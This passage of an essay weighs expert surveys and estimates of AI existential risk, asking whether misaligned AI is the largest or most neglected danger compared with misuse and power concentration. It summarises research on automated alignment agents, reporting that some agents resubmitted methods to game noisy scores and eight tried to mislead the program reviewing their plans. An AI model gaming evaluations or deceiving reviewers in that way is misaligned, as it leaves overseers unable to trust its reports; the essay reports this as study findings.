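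| | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the five scenarios | 10–12.5% | 15–18% |
| Other scenarios | 20% | 25% |
| The three misaligned-AI scenarios together | 50% | 45–54% (by addition) |

The median total for the three misaligned-AI scenarios is 50%, although their separate medians add up to 37.5% at most. This can happen when people disagree about which scenario is likely. If three researchers each gave 50% to a different scenario and 0% to the other two, the median for every scenario would be 0%, but the median total would be 50%.

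The researchers' median estimate of 50% doesn't settle whether misaligned AI accounts for more than half of the danger, because no majority of them put its share above 50% or below it. If "main" only means larger than any other single source, the case for misaligned AI is much stronger, since the median shares for war and misuse were each 12.5% or less.

Both results depend on how we classify the scenarios. The gradual scenario resembles gradual disempowerment, which some people would blame on competition. If we exclude it, the mean total for misaligned AI falls to between 30% and 36%. But if everything under "other" also involved misaligned AI, the mean total would be at least 70%. Some researchers described the scenarios they had in mind under "other", but most of those had no public write-up.

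The researchers also disagreed a great deal. Every scenario got 70% or more from at least one researcher, and 77% of the researchers gave 5% or less to at least one scenario. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett acknowledged several flaws in their survey. Their definition covered any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently. A reader pointed out that this seemed to include a nuclear war in a world without advanced AI, if aligned AI would have prevented the war. The researchers had meant to include such cases but agreed they should have said so. They also admitted that the scenarios might overlap, and said they would change many things if they ran the survey again.

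The definition also included futures that humanity survives but largely wastes, for instance because AI faithfully serves bad values. None of the five scenarios covered this, so a researcher worried about it would probably have had to choose "other".

Since entering the field, 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the scenario with a single dominant system. They may have come to think other scenarios were more likely without finding that one less plausible.

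### Christiano's own estimates

Paul Christiano, whose definition of alignment underlies the claim, published a breakdown of the risk in 2023. He estimated a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, by which he meant AI that makes human labour obsolete.

| What goes wrong | Probability | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| AI that people built takes over | 15% | 33% |
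| People's AI doesn't take over, but builds smarter AI that leads to a takeover | 7% | 15% |
| Most people die for other reasons, such as war or terrorism | 9% | 20% |
| Another failure, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments | 15% | 33% |

AI takeover accounts for 22 of the 46 percentage points, or 48%, which makes it the largest danger if we combine the first two rows, but not quite a majority. Christiano also put the chance that most people die within those ten years at 20%, and attributed 11 of those 20 points, or 55%, to AI takeover. Takeover therefore makes up a larger share of the risk of mass death than of the risk of a lost future.

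That difference means little, because Christiano said his answer might be 50% one day and 33% or 66% on another, and told readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure. He also wrote that only the 15% for AI built by people was really related to his job. He wouldn't recommend deferring to him even on that figure, and still less on the others.

Christiano told Filan that misalignment is the danger he thinks about most often, but by his estimates about half the total risk would remain even if nobody lost control to AI.

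Christiano's estimates also allow for the work he expects people to do to prevent a takeover. He put the chance that AI built by people would take over at 15%, but at about 50% if no one tried to prevent it. If his other dangers stayed as likely as before in the cases without a takeover, misaligned AI would then make up about three-quarters of the total risk. Christiano warned that "no effort" isn't a fully coherent assumption, since companies want products that work. But the comparison shows that a danger's share of the risk can be modest partly because people are expected to work hard on preventing it.

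Other people's estimates differ mainly because they disagree about how fragile the world is. One commenter gave numbers similar to Christiano's for takeover but was more sceptical of the other dangers, because the world seemed robust enough that only a deliberate effort could really derail it. William MacAskill has called the risk of an AI takeover high but not extremely high, giving a range of 1% to 40% as an example. The low end of that range is far below the 9% Christiano gives for war, terrorism and the like, while the high end exceeds his combined estimate for all the dangers other than takeover.

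Christiano may now be more worried about takeover than he was. In September 2026 he said he saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). But takeover's share of the total risk he sees may not have grown, because more capable AI could also have made him more worried about war or dictatorship.

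### A larger panel with a lower threshold

A newer study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), asked more people about more kinds of risk. It used the Delphi method to survey 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw one another's ratings and anonymous reasons and could revise their answers.

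The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe within five years. For each risk, they made one estimate assuming that companies and governments would carry on as before, and another assuming that companies and governments would make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

| Risk | As before | With practical efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
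| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Misaligned AI ranks below weapons and the centralisation of power in both columns, but the differences are small compared with the uncertainty. For example, the 95% interval for the centralisation of power in the first column runs from 12.1% to 24.8%.

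The top category, "dangerous capabilities", makes the ranking even harder to interpret because it covers AI that can deceive people, design weapons or copy itself, whether the harm comes from malicious people, misaligned AI or some other failure. Misalignment might well lead the table if most of the 21.5% came from misaligned AI, but misuse would be further ahead if most of it came from malicious people.

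We also cannot add the percentages to find each source's share. Eighteen of the 24 risks had a probability of at least 10%, so the sum would be well over 100%. A single catastrophe could involve several of the risks, and Saeri and colleagues did not ask how likely at least one was to happen.

Their threshold for a catastrophe was also far below the loss of humanity's future, at more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The study is therefore better evidence about large disasters in the near future than about the worst outcomes.

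Some of the rival sources hardly appear in the study. Its severity scale had no place for harm to animals or to AI systems, so even a vast expansion of factory farming by obedient AI might score very low. Gradual disempowerment is split between several categories. Under the definitions on MIT's web page about the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a person who stops making important decisions falls under loss of human agency, while that person's lost job falls under inequality or the devaluation of human effort.

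### What do surveys of AI researchers add?

The research project AI Impacts has surveyed much larger groups. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports its survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. More than half thought that six scenarios, including false information, authoritarian control and worsening inequality, deserved substantial or extreme concern. But a person can be extremely concerned about deepfakes without expecting them to end civilisation, so these answers don't show how respondents would divide the risk of an existential catastrophe.

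The same survey gives reason for caution about dividing the risk, because its median answers are inconsistent. AI Impacts asked about extinction or similar outcomes in several ways. According to its *FAQ*, the median answer was 5% for every question except one, which got 10%. That question asked about extinction or permanent disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. This can't be more likely than extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI in general, yet respondents gave it twice the probability.

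Different people answered different versions of the question, so the respondents weren't necessarily contradicting themselves. But naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. AI Impacts is right that the median answer is consistently at least 5%. The answers are much less useful for comparing loss of control with misuse, because a change in wording can double the result.

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes a further survey, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and released in September 2026. The Czech technology site SMARTmania, in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, gives a mean of 18% and a median of 10% for extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment. We can learn little about how the risk is divided from a single total like this, or from Carlsmith's estimate, which covers only power-seeking AI.

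Support for slowing AI doesn't show which dangers people fear, either. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Someone could hold that view because they feared rogue AI, engineered diseases or a dictator.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, divides AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It counts loss of control as a malfunction, which groups misaligned AI with ordinary unreliability and separates it from misuse. Because the report synthesises existing research, its categories organise the evidence and don't show how experts rank the risks.

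### Whose opinion counts?

The choice of experts can determine whether a survey attributes most of the risk to misaligned AI, even if no expert changes their mind. As an invented example, suppose alignment researchers attribute 70% of the risk to misaligned AI on average, and specialists in war and government attribute 30%. A panel of 60 alignment researchers and 15 of the other specialists would produce an average of 62%. With the numbers of experts reversed, the average would be 38%.

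People often choose a field because they already think its problem is important. They also know its dangers in more detail, which may make those dangers seem more likely. Excluding these specialists would not eliminate bias, because people who know little about how training can go wrong might dismiss misalignment too easily.

This matters a lot for the Delphi study, because its experts estimated probabilities only for risks they said they knew about. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk, so the gap between weapons and misaligned AI could partly reflect differences between the people who rated them. Saeri and colleagues also asked everyone to choose the three risks that most concerned them from the full list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5%. Misaligned AI was not in the top five. This question avoids the problem of separate groups,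 but it covered harm of any size over the next five years.

Recruitment can skew a sample further. Only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted for its latest survey responded, according to SMARTmania. The same article describes the nonprofit Palisade Research's interviews with current and former staff of leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda put it at 10% or more. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledged that they were unrepresentative, because safety teams were overrepresented and the people who agreed to talk mostly had something to say.

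Being good at forecasting is different from knowing about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares AI experts with superforecasters, people who have a strong record of accurate predictions. Asked when AI would be able to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time, the median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. We will eventually be able to check those forecasts, but forecasters can't build a similar track record on existential catastrophes, because nobody would be able to learn from the first one and try again.

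For the same reason, agreement among experts would be weaker evidence here than in a field where they regularly discover their mistakes. Saeri and colleagues found especially wide disagreement about misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation, which have no historical rates.

Their panel also finished eight months before the attack on Hugging Face. Asking the same people again would show how much the incidents of 2026 changed their minds. It would be even more useful to have each of them divide 100 points among sources that don't overlap, with a rule for classifying cases such as a company that knowingly releases a misaligned AI. They could do this once for disasters that kill a million people and once for the permanent loss of humanity's future.

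## Is misalignment the better problem to work on even if it is not the largest?

Misalignment could be the best problem to work on even if it accounts for much less than half of the total risk, because the value of extra work depends partly on what share of a danger it removes. The two main arguments for working on misalignment are that few people are trying to solve it and that machine-learning researchers are better suited to it than to fighting crime or dictatorship.

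### Who already works against each danger?

Police, armies, courts and regulators already work against malicious people. A terrorist who wants to release a disease has to evade intelligence services that have looked for such people since long before chatbots existed. Few institutions try to stop AI that nobody directs, and most of those are new and small.

This matters because the first people to work on a problem can take the best opportunities. Todd gives an example from health in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*. Many US government agencies will spend over $1 million to save a life, while some charities can save a child's life for about $3,000, because they work where cheap treatments still don't reach everyone.

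Headcounts support part of the argument. The estimates below come from several 80,000 Hours articles, including *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* and *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*.

| Group | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2022 | about 300 |
| At organisations that describe their work as AI safety, 2025 | 1,100 |
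| Working on any major risk from AI | a few thousand |
| Working on AI alignment and control | about 1,000 |
| Working on AI-enabled concentration of power | a few dozen |
| Employees of the Nature Conservancy, an environmental charity | 3,000–4,000 |
| Employees of the World Health Organization | over 8,000 |

Alignment is clearly neglected compared with public health or conservation, but perhaps a thirtieth as many people work on AI-enabled concentration of power. As of September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only one public round of grants for that problem, worth $4 million, though more money was available privately.

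The boundaries between these groups are unclear. The count of 1,100 includes about 600 people in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. Some of the technical researchers study how to stop users from tricking models into giving dangerous help, which is work against misuse. The number of people preventing misuse is even harder to estimate, since it could include anyone from a company's fraud team to a virologist who checks DNA orders.

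Defenders of alignment work could reply that the few dozen people are not our only protection from dictators, since governments, courts, journalists and universities have long tried to limit power. But these institutions have little experience of AI that could replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a coup needs. Armies and police are also doubtful protection, because a president who wanted to stay in office illegally might already command them.

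Similarly, AI companies want products that do what customers ask, so thousands of engineers who have never thought about extinction may be doing some alignment work. As 80,000 Hours points out, models misbehave despite this incentive. The incentive would also do little to reveal an AI that served customers well until it could take over. But if we count every judge as working against tyranny, we should also count engineers who make chatbots follow instructions as working against misalignment.

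So neglectedness is a fairly good argument for working on misalignment rather than terrorism. The argument fails when the alternative is working to prevent a seizure of power, at least if we count only people who work on the AI version of each problem.

### Why might takeover by AI still rank first?

80,000 Hours nevertheless considers takeover by AI the most pressing problem. Its list is meant to show which problems "most need more people working on them", so the ranking isn't only a judgement about size. It isn't obvious why a problem with 1,000 people working on it would need more help than one with a few dozen.

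Suppose that each doubling of the number of people working on a problem removes the same amount of risk. The value of one more worker is then roughly:

$$\text{value of one more worker} \approx \frac{k}{n}$$

Here *n* is the number of people already working on the problem, and *k* is larger for dangers that are bigger or easier to reduce. With 1,000 people on alignment and 30 on power concentration, an extra person would do about 33 times as much good on power concentration if *k* were the same for both. An extra person would do more good on alignment only if its *k* were more than about 33 times that of power concentration.

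The real gap may be smaller, because some alignment work, such as audits for hidden aims, also helps against power concentration. If 300 of the 1,000 alignment researchers did work that was just as useful against power concentration, 330 people would in effect be working on that problem, and alignment's *k* would need to be only about three times as large.

Work on power concentration may also be harder to do well. 80,000 Hours says nobody knows yet what works, because so few people have tried anything. Publicity could give ambitious people the idea of seizing power, or lead them to seize it because they expect someone else to do so first. The *k* for some projects could therefore be negative. Even good projects may not have room for many newcomers, since there are few jobs in the area.

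Alignment has its own problem with *k*. In the AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers, 70% wanted AI safety research to have higher priority, but most also thought alignment was harder than other problems in AI. Few people may work on a problem because there isn't much they can do about it. 80,000 Hours thinks there is useful work to do on alignment, and names many approaches that people could pursue now.

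History may also partly explain the ranking. According to *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025), 80,000 Hours has ranked risks from AI at the top since 2016, but its article on them was mainly about misalignment until it widened its coverage. It now lists loss of control first and extreme power concentration second. It puts "catastrophic AI misuse" among its emerging priorities, although engineered pandemics, which are third on the main list, could include the worst kind of misuse.

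### Does skill in machine learning favour alignment?

According to the argument from comparative advantage, people should do the work for which they give up the least. Suppose a machine-learning researcher could remove 10 units of risk a year through alignment or 6 through politics, and a lawyer could remove 1 through alignment or 5 through politics. The researcher is better at both jobs, but if the researcher works on alignment and the lawyer on politics, they remove 15 units a year, compared with 7 if they swap.

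This is a good reason for most machine-learning researchers not to become lobbyists. It is a much weaker reason to choose misalignment over other dangers, because many of those also need technical work. To make power grabs harder, 80,000 Hours suggests that researchers could:

- train AI to follow the law;
- test whether the written rules that companies train models to follow would let AI help with a power grab;
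- audit models for secret loyalties;
- improve security inside AI companies, so that nobody can tamper with a model's training.

All of these use skills that alignment researchers are likely to have or could learn. Their comparative advantage is in technical work, which they can also use to try to prevent a coup. Working on alignment doesn't necessarily help with every danger, since some alignment methods also make misuse easier.

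### Can AI do the alignment research?

The researcher's advantage may also be shrinking. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to build AI agents that do alignment research, and gave them ten known failures to fix in small open models. These included deception, power-seeking and exploiting flawed rewards. Two others involved deliberate attacks: jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into helping with something harmful, and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model reads.

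For each failure, four agents first reviewed earlier research. Five more then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one powerful chip, and shared the result with the others. A separate program scored the retrained models on three to five tests whose questions the agents never saw. It disqualified any method that made a model significantly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions. The agents were also not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.

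For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents didn't know about. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times the size of the originals.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20% for six human researchers' methods.

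The comparison is biased towards the agents. They could test an idea, see its score and improve it, while the people had to submit an idea without testing it. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts with noisy scores, so it is partly luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the comparison as a direct contest.

Another of their experiments gives better evidence about whether the agents need people. They started 30 new runs from a human idea and let the agents in 30 other runs choose their own direction. The human ideas did not improve the results.

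The agents are also cheap to run, at about $4 an hour each. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the chips that train the models, which is less than the $1,200 for one person working eight hours.

In a further test, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, its best attempt scored 65% on an automated audit, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is an encouraging sign that each generation of AI may be able to help align the next. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the score on that same audit, so the result may exaggerate how close the two versions are in other situations.

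### What is left for people to do?

The agents could make progress because someone had already identified each failure and built tests for it. This method doesn't work on failures that no one has noticed. The study was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the newer title sensibly drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized". Chen and colleagues also expect some dangerous behaviour to appear only when an AI works for days at a time. Testing for it would be slow, so alignment could fall behind progress in AI's abilities.

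Checking the agents' work takes effort too. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. In eight, it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating, but these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that the larger danger is research that looks convincing but is wrong. It could lead people to release a misaligned AI even if none of the agents doing the research meant to sabotage it. Some of the most important questions in alignment have no clear way to check whether an answer is right, and people are bad at judging the answers. One such question is whether good behaviour in a test is any evidence of how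 an AI will behave when it could do serious harm.

Another question is how to combine evidence. Suppose five tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous AI. If they fail independently, the chance that all five miss it is 0.001%. If they all depend on the same mistaken assumption, it could be as high as 10%. Someone who treated the tests as independent could therefore underestimate the chance of missing a dangerous AI by a factor of 10,000. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI to make this problem worse, because copies of the same model tend to share blind spots. Training AI to satisfy human reviewers could also mean that the mistakes that remain are mainly ones reviewers don't notice.

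For now, people have to decide which failures to look for, what the evidence means and whether an AI is safe enough to release. This may be mainly because nobody knows how to train AI to do these jobs reliably, rather than because people are good at them. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", until experiments forced them to give up the idea.

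The argument from comparative advantage is therefore weaker than it was a few years ago. It was strongest for designing training methods and running experiments, which AI can now do cheaply when there is a good way to test the results. The remaining alignment work requires judgement about uncertain evidence, as does much of the work on preventing power grabs. Knowing how models work still helps with both, so it is no longer as clear a reason to choose alignment.

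### Should people work first on the danger that comes first?

Some people would put misuse first because it becomes possible sooner, so we would face the danger from misaligned AI only if we survived misuse. An AI can help someone make a weapon long before it can defeat humanity on its own. If someone told every new model to become as powerful as possible and destroy the world, one of them would probably become dangerous before a model with a harmless task did.

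How much this matters depends on how likely misuse is to prevent the later danger. Suppose misaligned AI would cause catastrophe in 15% of the futures that get far enough to build it. If misuse had a 50% chance of ending civilisation first, the overall risk from misaligned AI would fall to 7.5%. If misuse had only a 2% chance, the risk would be 14.7%, almost unchanged. Terrorism seems much closer to the second case, since even a terrible attack would probably leave people able to keep developing AI.

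A permanent takeover by people seems more likely to come first than one by misaligned AI. A president already has an army and a legal claim to obedience, so the AI he needs to seize power might be less capable than one that had to start with nothing and overcome everyone.

A danger that arrives later can still need work sooner if it takes long enough to solve. Suppose misuse will become catastrophic in two years and the defences take one year to build, while misaligned AI will become catastrophic in six years and a solution takes eight. Work on misuse could wait a year, but work on misalignment should have started two years ago.

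There is good reason to expect alignment to take a long time. Bowkis and colleagues argue that trial and error isn't safe for very capable AI, because one overconfident judgement could release a system that nobody can stop. By contrast, governments can investigate a limited terrorist attack and then improve their defences.

But political safeguards can also take a long time. 80,000 Hours notes that about 50 years passed between the first scientific warnings about global warming and the Paris Agreement. Governments would also need to agree on limits to power before anyone gained enough power to remove those limits. The need for early preparation is therefore a much stronger reason to prioritise work on misalignment over work on terrorism than over work on a human takeover.

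Someone could still argue for waiting, because AI may soon do alignment research better and more cheaply than people can now. That is a reason to postpone experiments like those of Chen and colleagues, but not to postpone finding ways to check research that has no clear right answer. People will need those checks before they can rely on the AI's findings.

### Advice for one person and for a whole field

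As Christiano noted, the problem that deserves most of a field's researchers isn't always the best choice for the next researcher. Diminishing returns explain why. Suppose that quadrupling the number of people working on any problem doubles what they achieve, and that the same number of people achieve twice as much on problem A as on problem B. The table shows several ways to divide 100 people between A and B, with the results in arbitrary units of risk removed.

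| People on A | People on B | Total risk removed | Gain from one more on A | Gain from one more on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 20.0 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 95 | 5 | 21.7 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 80 | 20 | 22.4 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 50 | 21.2 | 0.14 | 0.07 |

The best division puts 80 people on A. But if 95 are already there, the next person will do about twice as much good on B as on A. Joining B is then the better choice for one person, but not for everyone who hears this advice. If 50 newcomers all joined B, the total would rise to 26.9, compared with 27.4 if they split evenly between the two problems.

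Skill can change the answer for a particular person. Someone three times as productive on A as on B would add about 0.31 on A, more than the 0.21 an average newcomer would add on B. This is the best version of the argument from comparative advantage, because it depends on what one person can do rather than on which problem is more important.

If A is alignment and B is AI-enabled concentration of power, the estimated split of 1,000 people to a few dozen is even more lopsided than 95 to 5. The returns in the example are invented, so this doesn't prove that the next researcher should switch. But someone who thinks the two dangers are of similar size, and could do useful work on either, has good reason to consider switching. Similarly, 80,000 Hours advises most people to keep the risk of extreme power concentration in mind instead of working on it directly, but says that working on it is probably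 the best option for those who are well placed to help.
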